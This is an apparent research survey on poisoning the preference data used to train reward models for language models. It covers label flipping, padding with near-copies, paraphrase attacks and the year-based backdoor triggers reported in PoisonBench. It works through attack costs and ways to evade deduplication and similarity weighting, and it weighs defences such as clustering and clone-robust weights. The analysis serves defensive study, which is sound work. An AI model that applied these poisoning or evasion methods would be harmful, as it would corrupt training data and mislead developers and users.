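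Contributors to open datasets can insert false labels as freely as any other data supplier, and *PoisonBench* and *Best-of-Venom* both assume an attacker in roughly this position. The operator of a training service can also insert false labels, even when everyone who produced the data was honest. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a platform that finds the customer's preference pairs on a chosen topic and reverses their labels before training the reward model. Checking the original file would not reveal the changes, because the platform makes them after the upload.

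*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary users can poison a model even if they can only choose prompts and vote on answers. A user writes a prompt that sometimes makes the model produce a false statement, then votes for that statement whenever it appears. If the developer trains on the votes, the model can start repeating the falsehood in other conversations. The researchers used this method to teach a model about an animal that doesn't exist, make it spread fake financial news and make it write insecure code. They report that a few hundred votes were enough.

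To estimate the most that preference training could teach, the researchers first let the attacker write the answers directly. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, the model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

Two hundred examples made up a tenth of that training set. One user of a popular chatbot would contribute a far smaller share of the feedback, and the experiment doesn't show what happens at that share. The imaginary animal is probably the easiest case, since no other user votes on it. If the falsehood were about a subject people often ask about, other users' honest votes would count against it.

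### What each method costs in the three-answer example

The win rates in the proof by Procaccia and colleagues can be used to compare directly how much data each attack requires, although neither that paper nor the poisoning studies make this comparison. Suppose the dataset has 100 comparisons for each of the three pairs, 300 in all, with results that match the expected win rates. Answer $a$ leads $b$ by 1.59 wins to 1.50, and the attacker wants $b$ to come first.

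Flipping a label from "$a$ beats $b$" to "$b$ beats $a$" lowers $a$'s total by 0.01 and raises $b$'s by 0.01. Five flips reduce $a$ to 1.54 and raise $b$ to 1.55. Adding false records instead of flipping existing ones takes about twice as many changes, because the genuine wins for $a$ remain in the data.

Padding with one copy of $c$ creates three new pairs. If annotators compare each of them 100 times, the dataset doubles. The attacker can save money by skipping the comparisons between $c$ and its copy and collecting only as many of the others as needed. Solving the Bradley-Terry fit for unequal numbers of comparisons shows that comparing the copy 48 times with $a$ and 48 times with $b$ is just enough.

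| Method | Records changed or added | Size of dataset afterwards | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip labels between $a$ and $b$ | 5 changed | 300 | 5 |
| Add false wins for $b$ over $a$ | 10 added | 310 | 10 |
| Add a copy of $c$ and compare it fully | 300 added | 600 | None |
| Add a copy of $c$ and compare it only with $a$ and $b$ | 96 added | 396 | None |
| Use a copy of $c$ in place of some comparisons between $a$ and $b$ | 25 replaced | 300 | None |

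The last row applies to a supplier who interferes before the labelling begins. The supplier orders 75 comparisons between $a$ and $b$ and 25 that compare the copy with $a$ and $b$, instead of 100 between $a$ and $b$. This costs the same as an honest dataset, so padding is expensive mainly for someone who has to add to an existing dataset.

In this example, $a$ and $b$ are close, and 100 comparisons per pair are too few to rank them reliably. With that many, $b$ would finish ahead of $a$ about 22% of the time even without interference. More data would make the ranking more reliable, but the amounts of flipping and padding needed would both grow in proportion, so false labels would keep their advantage.

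False labels can also be hard to spot. Five flips lower the win rate of $a$ over $b$ from 64% to 59%, and the standard error with 100 comparisons is about five percentage points. A developer who had other annotators repeat the comparisons could not tell whether someone had lied or the samples differed by chance. With enough repeated comparisons, though, the discrepancy would become clear. Repeating the comparisons in a padded dataset would never reveal a problem, because honest annotators would confirm the labels and $b$ would still come first. The developer would have to examine the mix of answers, for instance with a filter that detects copies.

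### Paraphrases with false labels

An attacker could combine the two methods by writing paraphrases of the target answer and recording false wins for them. If the reward model scores all the paraphrases alike, ten false wins spread over ten wordings have no more effect than ten for a single wording. But rewording avoids exact repetition, which developers can easily find, and it might help the model learn the general point instead of one particular sentence.

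*PoisonBench* and *Best-of-Venom* both come close to this mixed attack. Each rewrites preferred answers to include a subject the attacker has chosen, then labels the rewritten answers as better than the rejected ones. Many of these labels may be correct. *PoisonBench* scored its answers with a separate reward model, and the rewritten answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones for all four subjects. For Tesla, the original answers averaged 60.6, the rewritten answers 59.5 and the rejected answers 55.3.

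In *Best-of-Venom*, a reward model trained on clean SHP data agreed with 80% of the labels that put a rewritten answer above a rejected one, but only 73% of the genuine labels in the same dataset. Some of the other added pairs were much less credible, such as those that put a rejected answer above a rewritten one with the wrong sentiment. Across all types of added pairs, the clean reward models would have agreed with about 61% of the added labels on SHP and 52% on HH-RLHF.

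These attacks therefore depend partly on which comparisons the attacker leaves out. The poisoned data include the chosen subject in winning answers but never compare a rewritten answer with its original. On HH-RLHF, the clean reward model preferred the original 78% of the time, so honest labels for those pairs would have taught the reward model that the additions usually make an answer worse. Like padding, the attack gains from a skewed choice of answers, but it works by teaching the reward model to value a feature that it can recognize in answers to any prompt. Average win rates within one set of answers don't capture that effect.

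Only limited evidence suggests that varied wording makes such a lesson spread further. Hillel and colleagues found that mixing several phrasings of the attacker's prompts, instead of using one, made the model about 2.5% more accurate in reproducing the planted content in open-ended answers, but made no significant difference in multiple-choice tests. They varied the prompts, not the answers, so they didn't directly test false labels on paraphrases.

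In *PoisonBench*, Fu and colleagues found that an attack trained on a single trigger question transferred poorly to paraphrases of it. The original question reduced the helpfulness of Llama-3-8b by 48 points, while six paraphrases reduced it by 8 on average. For Qwen-1.5-14b, the figures were 50 and 13. The attack spread much better when training included two related triggers and clean examples. The researchers poisoned prompts that gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 and left those for 2022 and 2023 clean. Both models then became less helpful for 2026 and 2027 too, but not for 2020 or 2021. They had apparently learned when the bad behaviour should start, probably because the examples covered years before and after that point.

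Learning to prefer an answer also doesn't guarantee that a model will write it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted the *PoisonBench* method to make models express negative views about AI when a prompt touched on the subject. Even with 10% of the training pairs teaching this preference, what the models learned carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. Varied wording might narrow that gap, but none of these studies compared otherwise identical models trained on repeated versus reworded answers with the same false labels.

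### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares honest padding with false labels at equal budgets on a reward model. Fleisig and colleagues tried both copied models and false votes, but only on leaderboard data.

The Paris experiment by Procaccia and colleagues comes closest to comparing padding with false labels, because its padding changed the ranking without making the dataset larger. But it didn't include a version with flipped labels.

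About 222 of the original 1,000 comparisons were between descriptions of romance and art. Based on the expected win rates, reversing about 11 of those labels in favour of art would bring the two topics level. Reversing about 28 would shift their average win rates as much as the padding should have done by putting a restaurant description into roughly 440 comparisons. The researchers could test this by flipping 28 labels in the original dataset and training the same small network again. They would need to repeat all three versions with fresh samples to rule out chance.

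## What a deduplication step catches

Developers who merge public preference datasets usually remove duplicates first. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes one such step in enough detail to work out what it misses. The team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs, called SynPref-40M, from more than 40 public sources and trained a family of reward models on the 26 million pairs left after curation. The best of these models beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks.

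The deduplication step compares the conversation so far, the chosen answer and the rejected answer in each record. If all three match exactly across records, the pipeline keeps one copy. Changing a single word in any of the three prevents a match, so paraphrases stay in the data. An answer repeated word for word in twenty records also stays if each record pairs it with a different answer.

What the check would do to the padded three-answer example depends on how the supplier stores the data:

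| Storage | Added version of $c$ | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in every comparison | Paraphrases | Removes nothing, and $b$ still comes first |
| One row per pair, with the majority's choice | A paraphrase | Removes nothing, and $b$ still comes first |
| One row per pair, with the majority's choice | Identical text | Removes the copy's rows and undoes the padding |
| One row per vote, with fixed wording | Either | Leaves one win each way for every pair, so all answers tie |

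The Paris experiment by Procaccia and colleagues matches the first row, since every comparison had newly written answers. The last row describes a side effect that has little to do with padding. If 64 annotators chose $a$ over $b$ and 36 chose $b$ over $a$, the check keeps one record of each kind. That would stop someone from entering a genuine vote several times, but it would also erase the majority.

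### Whether later curation would help

The rest of the Skywork pipeline tests labels. In the first stage, human annotators check some of the pairs, with help from search engines and language models. The team then trains a reward model, finds the checked pairs it gets wrong, and retrieves up to eight similar pairs for each from the unchecked pool. The search compares prompts and task descriptions. If a prompt has many redundant answers, all eight pairs could be versions of the same comparison, so this stage might even concentrate the redundancy.

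The second stage handles tens of millions of pairs automatically. It uses a "gold" reward model, trained only on pairs that people have checked. One filter keeps a pair if the gold model agrees with the label and either a group of language models or the best reward model from the first stage also agrees.

This filter can't detect copies, but it could stop padding from working, because it removes the disagreement that padding needs. Suppose there are 100 votes per pair, the gold model ranks the answers $a$, $b$, $c$, and the other models agree. The filter then discards 36 votes for $b$ over $a$, 36 for $c$ over $b$ and 55 for $c$ over $a$. All the remaining votes fit the order $a$, $b$, $c$, so no number of copies of $c$ can change it. But the filter has discarded 127 of 300 honest votes, including the majority that preferred $c$ to $a$. If padding had already led the gold model to rank $b$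 first, the same filter would remove the votes for $a$ over $b$ and preserve the padded result.

Liu and colleagues treat cycles in the data as inconsistencies to correct. They trained an experimental model that also used discarded pairs, with the labels reversed. People who checked a sample of the reversed labels agreed with 92% of them. That is believable for this dataset, where the team estimates that about three-quarters of the pairs have fairly objective answers. In the three-answer example, however, the cycle comes from real differences in taste, so reversing labels would falsify honest votes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their annotation rules may not fully capture minority preferences.

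### Redundancy without an attacker

More than 99% of the pairs in SynPref-40M contain prompts or answers that language models wrote, so it matters how often models repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. They compared the answers' embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

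Using several models doesn't guarantee varied answers either. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt will always look more alike than answers to unrelated prompts, because they share a subject and a style. Using the original study's data, they found that pairs of answers giving different ideas for the same prompt still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so an average of 0.8 is less striking than it appears.

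They don't dispute that the models favour a few ideas. When they asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. If a pipeline drew pairs at random from those answers, about 65% would compare one river metaphor with another. Any other metaphor would face a river about four times in five, so its average win rate would mostly reflect how often it beats rivers. The data would resemble a heavily padded dataset, even though nobody planned it. But two river metaphors are not necessarily near-copies. Annotators may much prefer one to the other, and neither study measured this.

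A developer who generates the answers can reduce this repetition by changing the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several rewordings on 12 topics, including one that told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers that a language model could classify, the strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%, but they didn't clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

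Merging datasets adds another kind of redundancy. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five public preference datasets and found that TuluDPO overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback. Their answers to the same prompts generally differ only in minor, mostly stylistic ways, probably because related models wrote them. The triple check would keep both versions because the wording differs.

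Adding more public preference data doesn't necessarily improve a reward model. Liu and colleagues trained one on almost all the popular public datasets, and it averaged 68.9 on their benchmarks, compared with 69.4 for a model trained on the best single dataset. The collection included three mixtures made for Tülu 3 models and four for OLMo 2 models. These mixtures probably share many prompts, so redundancy may partly explain the lower score, but bad labels may too.

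Djuhera and colleagues also suspected that many pairs consist of two nearly identical answers. In four of the five datasets, an independent reward model's scores matched the recorded choice only 70–80% of the time. In one of these, HelpSteer, the two answers' scores were often very close. This is weak evidence of copying, because two quite different answers can get the same score. Comparisons between two copies also barely affect the ranking, so the relevant rate for padding is the share of near-copies among all the answers to a prompt, across every pair that includes the prompt. The figures from Jiang and colleagues are a closer guide to that rate, but they describe freshly sampled answers, and a preference dataset may contain more or fewer near-copies after filtering.

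### Keeping one pair per prompt

To remove the overlap between TuluDPO and UltraFeedback, Djuhera and colleagues computed a fingerprint of each prompt and kept one pair per fingerprint, the one whose preferred answer had the highest reward-model score. Keeping one pair per prompt is much stricter than the triple check, and it leaves no set of answers to which redundant ones could be added.

Keeping only one record per prompt is also very wasteful when a prompt has several useful comparisons. In the three-answer example, it would keep one record out of 300, selected using a reward model. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 people's judgements of each pair in their dataset to study disagreement, and this method would destroy that information.

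Djuhera and colleagues' final dataset was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and produced better models. They also filtered it by quality and subject, so the improvement can't be credited to deduplication alone.

A manipulator could get around the fingerprint by rewording the prompt, but reworded prompts also turn up naturally. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a test of reward models using prompts from seven public sources. After removing exact matches, they found 192 near-duplicates among 3,563 prompts, or about 5%.

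### Matching sequences of words

Liu and colleagues already use a looser comparison to keep benchmark questions out of the training data. They remove any record that shares 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. About 23% of the records flagged in the first round were false alarms.

If applied to answers to the same prompt, this test would catch any copy longer than 25 words with a single word changed. It is easy to evade deliberately, since changing four well-placed words in a 60-word answer breaks every 13-word match. A thorough paraphrase would pass even if its writer weren't trying to evade the test.

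Matching shorter word sequences catches more paraphrases but flags more honest answers. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". A test that looks for any shared five-word sequence would flag both descriptions, even if the rest of the text differed. It would also flag answers that share a quotation, a standard safety warning or a few routine lines of code.

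### Grouping answers by their embeddings

Embeddings can reveal a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. Zhou and Li used them to find near-duplicate prompts through greedy clustering. In the usual form of this method, the first prompt starts a cluster. Each later prompt joins a cluster if it is similar enough to that cluster's first member, and otherwise starts its own. Zhou and Li set the threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.70 and kept one prompt per cluster. They later used the same threshold to decide whether a rewritten prompt counted as a paraphrase.

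That threshold may work for prompts on many subjects, but answers to a single prompt start out much more alike. The figures below come from Schaeffer and colleagues, except those in the last row, which Jiang and colleagues measured with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, using a language model's labels | 54% | 20% |
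| Different ideas, using clusters of embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs | 81% | 61% |

With a threshold of 0.7, a check would treat more than half of the pairs with different ideas as duplicates. It could easily merge a metaphor about a river with one about a thief. At 0.8, it would still merge between a fifth and a third of such pairs, and it would miss more real paraphrases. Zhou and Li used a different embedding model from the other two groups, so 0.70 isn't quite equivalent in both cases. A developer would have to set the threshold using pairs known to be paraphrases and pairs known to differ, ideally for each type of prompt.

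Greedy clustering can also group dissimilar answers. Two answers can each have a similarity of 0.70 to the first member of a cluster but, in the worst case, a similarity of about zero to each other.

A more basic problem is that embeddings measure how similar two texts are, while copies are answers that annotators value equally. Code-Preference-Pairs, another dataset in the November 2025 comparison, pairs working programs with versions that contain deliberately inserted bugs. The two programs may be almost identical as text, but merging them would delete the distinction between working and buggy code that the dataset is supposed to teach.

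The long-winded paraphrase of $b$ that loses to the original 90% of the time is a harder case. Merging the two would stop $b$ from gaining easy wins over its weaker version, but it would also remove real evidence that annotators dislike wordy answers, a preference a developer may well want the reward model to learn.

### Counting versions and contributors

Before deleting answers that fall into the same group, a developer can count them, which may show whether something odd has happened. In the Paris experiment, food made up a third of the original answers, while food and restaurants together made up half of the padded ones. With about 2,000 answers in each dataset, a jump that large would almost never happen by chance.

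Counts for a single prompt are much less informative. If a model writes about food and two other topics equally often, at least two of four answers will be about food 41% of the time. An equal split is also a poor standard, because models favour some answers, such as comparing time to a river. It would be better to sample new answers from the models the supplier used and compare the share of each kind of answer with its share in the supplier's data. This would still miss a supplier who deliberately picked a model that favours the answer they wanted to copy.

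Counting near-copies by contributor combines evidence from many prompts. Someone who adds one near-copy to each of 1,000 prompts may not make any single prompt look suspicious, but their overall rate could stand out. They could hide that rate by splitting the work among several accounts. An honest contributor who specializes in mathematics might also have a high rate, because correct solutions tend to resemble each other, and deleting that person's extra answers would remove good data.

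These counts also require the developer to know who supplied each record. Djuhera and colleagues point out that TuluDPO inherited data from earlier mixtures without information about individual records. Once a developer has merged such datasets, they may be unable to count by contributor.

### Merging a group and fitting the scores again

Redundancy matters only if it changes the scores. A developer could test this directly by merging one group of similar answers at a time:

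1. Group the answers to a prompt and fit the scores as usual.
2. Replace one group with a single answer. Its win rate against each remaining answer is the average for the group's members, and comparisons within the group drop out.
3. Give the merged answer the same weight as any other single answer.
4. Fit the scores again and see whether the order has changed.

The third step is essential. If the developer treats $c$ and its copy as one answer but keeps all their records at full weight, the fit still includes twice as many comparisons with $c$, and $b$ still leads $a$ by 0.14 to 0.04. Giving the merged answer the weight of one answer restores the original scores and $a$'s lead, which shows that $b$ led only because $c$ was in the set twice.

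This audit doesn't delete any data, and it ignores harmless redundancy. If all annotators share the same Bradley-Terry scores and there are enough comparisons, merging true copies doesn't change the order, so the developer can leave the group alone.

The audit depends on grouping the answers correctly. If the developer fails to recognize the copy of $c$, the audit finds nothing. If they mistakenly merge $a$ with $c$ in the original data, one member of the merged answer wins 64% of its comparisons with $b$ and the other wins 36%, so the merged answer ties with $b$. The lead of $a$ then wrongly appears to depend on redundancy.

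Chance can also change the order when two answers are close. The developer should compare each result with the effect of discarding the same amount of data at random, as Fleisig and colleagues did when they removed families of models from a leaderboard.

Computation is another obstacle, because retraining a large reward model for every group in 26 million pairs would be impractical. A developer could instead fit simple Bradley-Terry scores to the groups on suspicious prompts, which takes very little computation. But this requires several comparisons per prompt, and there is nothing to merge when a prompt has only one pair.

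If the order changes, the developer still has to decide which version to trust. Merging answers loses information if they differ in ways that annotators care about. The developer can also reduce the answers' weight instead of deleting or merging them.

### Wrong labels and intent

Filters for wrong labels check whether the chosen answer in each record is better, so they can't detect padding whose labels are honest. The Skywork filter can remove honest labels, as the example above showed, but it does so because they conflict with its models' judgements, whether or not the dataset contains copies.

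Djuhera and colleagues also tested a filter that keeps only pairs with a large gap between the two answers' scores. In a padded dataset, the filter would first remove the pairs that compare $c$ with its copy, which have no effect on the ranking anyway.

None of these checks can show that somebody added the copies on purpose. A model that repeats itself or a merger of two datasets can leave the same near-copies as an attacker. Even identical text proves little, because people who complete the phrase "as busy as a" will often choose the same word, as Schaeffer and colleagues note.

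The copied answer can also mislead an investigator about who benefits, since copies of $c$ help $b$. It would be more suspicious if a contributor's extra answers helped the same company or political view on many unrelated prompts. But a language model with that leaning could produce the same pattern without the contributor noticing. Records of how the contributor generated and selected the answers would be much better evidence than the answers themselves.

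A developer needs evidence of whether the copying was deliberate to decide whether to keep working with a supplier. The developer can correct the scores without that evidence, because accidental copies shift them just as much as deliberate ones.

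## Weighting answers by their similarity to others

A developer can also keep every answer and make similar ones share their influence. Procaccia and colleagues designed a version of the Bradley-Terry fit, called weighted maximum likelihood, that does this. The developer chooses a measure of the distance between answers instead of deciding which ones are duplicates, and the protection depends on how good that measure is.

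### How the weights enter the fit

An embedding turns each answer into a point. The developer also chooses an answer space $S$, a bounded region that should contain every possible answer to the prompt. Each point in $S$ belongs to the nearest answer in the data, and an answer's weight is its share of the space:

$$u(x) = \frac{\text{volume of the points in } S \text{ nearest to } x}{\text{volume of } S}$$

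Answers that tie for a point split it equally, so the weights add up to 1. Isolated answers usually get larger weights than answers in a crowded part of the space.

The fit multiplies each comparison by the weights of both its answers. The objective from the first section becomes

$$-\sum_{x \neq y} u(x)\,u(y)\,w(x,y)\,\log P(x \succ y) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x u(x)\,r(x)^2$$

Equal weights give the ordinary fit. With unequal weights, the scores rank the answers by a weighted average win rate, $\sum_y u(y)\,w(x,y)$. An answer's weight therefore determines how much it counts as an opponent of the others, but a low weight doesn't lower the answer's own score.

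Procaccia and colleagues also show that the weighted objective approximates an ordinary fit to a dataset containing every point in $S$, where each real answer stands in for the imaginary ones nearest to it. If $S$ includes many answers that nobody would write, the real answers nearest to them therefore gain influence.

### The three-answer example with weights

Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ start with a third of the weight each. Adding an exact copy of $c$ leaves $a$ and $b$ with a third each and gives $c$ and its copy a sixth each. The weighted average win rate of $a$ is then

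$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.50) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.64) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.45) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.45) = 0.53$$

which is the same as before. The rates of $b$ and $c$ stay at 0.50 and 0.47, so the original scores return and $a$ is first again.

The equal starting weights are an assumption. The real weights depend on where the embedding places the answers. If $c$'s region covered half the space and $a$ and $b$ shared the rest equally, the weighted fit would put $b$ first even before anyone added a copy. The method aims to keep the ranking stable, but that ranking can still be a poor summary of what annotators want.

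Merging identical answers before an ordinary fit is simpler and, as Procaccia and colleagues note, gives the same protection against exact copies. But a near-copy of $c$, however close, would still count as a second $c$ and put $b$ first. Merging all answers within some cutoff distance only moves the problem to the cutoff, since an answer just outside it still counts in full.

### What the theorem guarantees

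The guarantee concerns an added answer $x'$ that lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of an existing answer $x$. Write $r$ for the scores before the addition and $r'$ for the scores after it. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of answers and every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is an $\varepsilon > 0$ small enough that

$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every existing answer } z$$

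Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit has this property under two assumptions. First, the recorded win rates must match the true ones, which requires many honest labels. Second, annotators must value nearby answers similarly, as in the first section's definition of near-copies.

Their proof turns the old fitting problem into the new one in three steps:

1. Keep the old answers but use the new weights, giving $x$ the combined weight of $x$ and $x'$. A nearby addition shifts the other regions' boundaries only slightly, so the objective hardly changes.
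2. Split $x$ into two answers with identical win rates, and divide its weight between them. This changes no score at all, as in the example with $c$ and its copy.
3. Replace the borrowed win rates of $x'$ with its real ones. Annotators value the two answers almost equally, so the objective again hardly changes.

The first and third steps also rely on a small change in the objective not moving the scores far. This holds because the penalty on large scores makes the objective curve upwards like a bowl. The objective rises with the square of the distance from its lowest point, so a change in the objective proportional to $\varepsilon$ can move that point by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. To halve the largest possible change in the scores, the near-copy must therefore be four times closer.

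A smaller minimum weight makes the bowl flatter and the guarantee looser. If a manipulator adds many near-copies in turn, each one can create another tiny weight. The proof chooses $\varepsilon$ separately for each set of answers, so the required distance may shrink as the set grows. The survey by Halpern and colleagues defines robustness more strictly, with one $\varepsilon$ that works for every set, and the original proof does not establish that version.

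### A near-copy in the unit square

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three answers at corners of a unit square. The answers at (0, 0) and (1, 1) get weights of 0.375, and the one at (1, 0) gets 0.25. When they add a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1), the near-copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025.

The pair's combined weight is now 0.420, up from 0.375. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the increase becomes negligible as the near-copy gets closer. The increase is larger when the near-copy is further away. With the near-copy at (0.5, 1), halfway along the top edge, the same calculation gives a combined weight of 0.516.

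A manipulator could therefore give an answer more influence by writing paraphrases of it that lie far apart in the embedding. Procaccia and colleagues don't test this inference from the geometry. To pad the three-answer data in favour of $b$, the manipulator would write versions of $c$ that annotators treat alike but that differ as much as possible in vocabulary, format and style.

### The Paris answers under weighting

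In the Paris experiment, adding restaurant answers changed the winner under the ordinary fit but hardly moved the average scores under the weighted fit.

To compute the weights, Procaccia and colleagues took the unit cube in 1,500 dimensions as the answer space, drew 100,000 random points from it, and assigned each to the nearest answer. They acknowledge that many points in this cube may not correspond to any reasonable answer, so they also tried a second space, limited to points whose coordinates are all within a factor of two of the corresponding coordinates of some actual answer. With that space, romance had the highest score both with and without the restaurant answers. But the second space depends on the answers in the data, so adding an answer can change the space, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed space.

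The result agrees with the theory, but it is hard to tell whether the theory explains it. OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, so every answer lies within two units of the answers' centre, while a typical point in the cube lies more than ten units from that centre. From there, all the answers are almost equally distant, so the weights may reflect how far an answer sticks out in some direction as much as how many others resemble it. Procaccia and colleagues report the scores but not the weights, which would show whether food and restaurant answers shared one topic's influence.

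The random points are also sparse, at about 50 per answer. If an answer isn't the nearest one to any point, it gets a weight of zero and its comparison drops out. If a random half of the answers got zero weight, only about a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons would remain.

### A different way to share the weight

Damien Berriaud and Roger Wattenhofer of ETH Zürich studied the same problem for benchmarks, the collections of tests that researchers use to compare AI models. Many similar tests give an advantage to models that do well on that kind of task. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, list what a weighting scheme should do:

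- give every item some weight
- give items in symmetrical positions equal weight
- give items that are close together similar weights
- change the weights only slightly when the items move slightly
- leave distant items' weights almost unchanged when someone adds a near-copy

They also considered requiring a group's total weight to stay almost constant however many near-copies it contains, but this conflicts with the rules on symmetry and similar weights. Suppose one item stands alone and three others form a small cluster far away, with one member on the left and a very tight pair on the right. Splitting the weight in half at each level gives the left-hand member a quarter of the total and each of the pair an eighth. As the whole cluster shrinks, its members become nearly identical, yet the left-hand member still has twice the weight of each of the others.

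The scheme they chose works like a local vote. Each point within a radius $R$ of at least one item has one vote, split equally among all the items within $R$ of that point. An item's weight is its share of all the votes. Two near-copies are within $R$ of almost the same points, so they split the votes from those points. The table applies both schemes to the square, with $R = 0.4$ for the local vote.

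| | Nearest region | Local vote |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of (1, 1) with no near-copy | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| Joint weight with a near-copy at (0.9, 1) | 0.420 | 0.367 |
| Split between original and near-copy | 0.025 and 0.395 | 0.183 each |
| Joint weight with a near-copy at (0.5, 1) | 0.516 | 0.465 |

Under both schemes, the pair gains weight as the near-copy moves away, but the schemes differ mainly in how they divide that weight between the two answers. Berriaud and Wattenhofer criticize the nearest-region weights because they can differ greatly between answers that lie close together and jump when two answers become identical. Moving the near-copy from (0.9, 1) to (0.99, 1) would cut the original's weight to 0.0025, but an exact copy would leave it with half of 0.375. They also object that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of answer space. Their scheme replaces that choice with a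 single radius, which a developer still has to set.

The uneven split is harmless if annotators treat the two answers exactly alike, because then only their combined weight affects the other scores. It becomes a weakness when similar answers differ in quality.

Neither scheme is easy to compute exactly in many dimensions, but random sampling helps approximate them. For the local vote, the number of samples Berriaud and Wattenhofer need doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. For a prompt with ten answers, their formula requires about three million samples per answer to keep the error to at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. That is manageable for one prompt, but doing it for millions of prompts would take a lot of computation.

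The local vote has a worse problem in high dimensions. In two dimensions, discs whose centres are a tenth of a radius apart overlap by 94%. In 1,500 dimensions, balls at the same relative distance overlap by only about 5%, so a near-copy would count almost as a separate answer. A much larger radius would restore the overlap but would also make unrelated answers share votes.

### Weights that use only distances

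In a follow-up study, *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) consider campaigns that flood social media with versions of one message. For each cutoff distance up to a maximum $\alpha$, their method connects every two posts that are closer together than the cutoff, without using volumes. In its simplest form, posts with exactly the same connections form a group, every group gets equal weight, and the members of each group split its weight. A post's final weight is its average weight over all the cutoffs.

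The method works with any measure of distance, and a computer can calculate the weights exactly in a reasonable time. Berriaud and colleagues also prove a limit on the combined weight of a message and its variants. This limit depends on how far the variants spread, not on how many there are, but it is loose. With ten original posts, it rules out nothing once the variants lie more than $\alpha/200$ from the message.

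The method did much better than that in simulations. When an attacker added 20 close variants of one post to a feed of 26, equal weighting gave the campaign almost half the feed. The new weights reduced its share to that of a few independent posts. In larger campaigns, the share levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the variants' spread.

In the three-answer example, suppose $a$ and $b$ lie further than $\alpha$ from every other answer, and a manipulator adds paraphrases of $c$ that are all equally far from $c$ and from one another. To put $b$ first, a single paraphrase must be at least $0.55\alpha$ from $c$. Three paraphrases need a distance of only $0.27\alpha$, and ten need $0.18\alpha$. Below about $0.14\alpha$, no number of paraphrases is enough. A larger $\alpha$ therefore makes manipulation harder, but it also makes honest answers with different content share weight.

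### Close in the embedding but different in quality

The schemes protect a ranking only if annotators value nearby answers similarly. Text embeddings can place answers of different value close together, as the pairs of working and buggy programs in Code-Preference-Pairs show. Halpern and colleagues remark that weighting replaces the task of detecting duplicates with that of specifying when answers count as close.

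A manipulator can exploit the mismatch in at least two ways. One is to add a worse version of an answer they want to promote. In the ordinary fit, adding the long-winded paraphrase of $b$, which loses to $b$ 90% of the time, put $b$ first. If the embedding places the paraphrase next to $b$ and the two share $b$'s weight equally, $b$ still comes first by almost the same margin. The weighting prevents the paraphrase from reducing the influence of $a$ and $c$, but $b$ still benefits from its easy wins against the paraphrase.

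The other attack works *because* of the weighting. The manipulator adds a flawed version of $a$ and another of $b$, each worded almost like the original but with an obvious error. If annotators always reject the flawed versions, the additions help $a$ and $b$ equally in the ordinary fit, and $a$ stays first. The weighted fit splits each original's weight equally with its flawed version, so comparisons with $c$ count for relatively more. Since $b$ does better than $a$ against $c$, $b$ moves into first place.

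The table gives the average win rates of $a$ and $b$, assuming each original answer starts with a third of the weight and shares it equally with any added version.

| Added answers | Ordinary fit: $a$ | Ordinary fit: $b$ | Weighted fit: $a$ | Weighted fit: $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **0.53** | 0.50 | **0.53** | 0.50 |
| Exact copy of $c$ | 0.51 | **0.53** | **0.53** | 0.50 |
| Long-winded version of $b$ | 0.58 | **0.60** | 0.54 | **0.57** |
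| Flawed versions of $a$ and $b$ | **0.72** | 0.70 | 0.67 | **0.69** |

An uneven split can make both attacks stronger. In the unit square, the near-copy got 94% of the pair's weight. If the long-winded paraphrase got that much, $b$'s lead over $a$ would triple to about 0.07.

These calculations don't contradict the theorem, because its second assumption rules out large differences in value between very close answers. But they suggest that a developer needs an embedding trained to separate good answers from bad ones. Reward models already learn something like this, but using one to set the weights would be circular if it had been trained on the same padded data.

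The guarantee also doesn't cover false labels. Weighting can limit their effect when they are attached to many close paraphrases, because the paraphrases share their influence. But it can magnify the effect of a false label on an isolated answer. If that answer has ten times the average weight, its comparisons count ten times as much, so an attacker who can falsify labels would do well to target unusual answers.

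### What common answers lose

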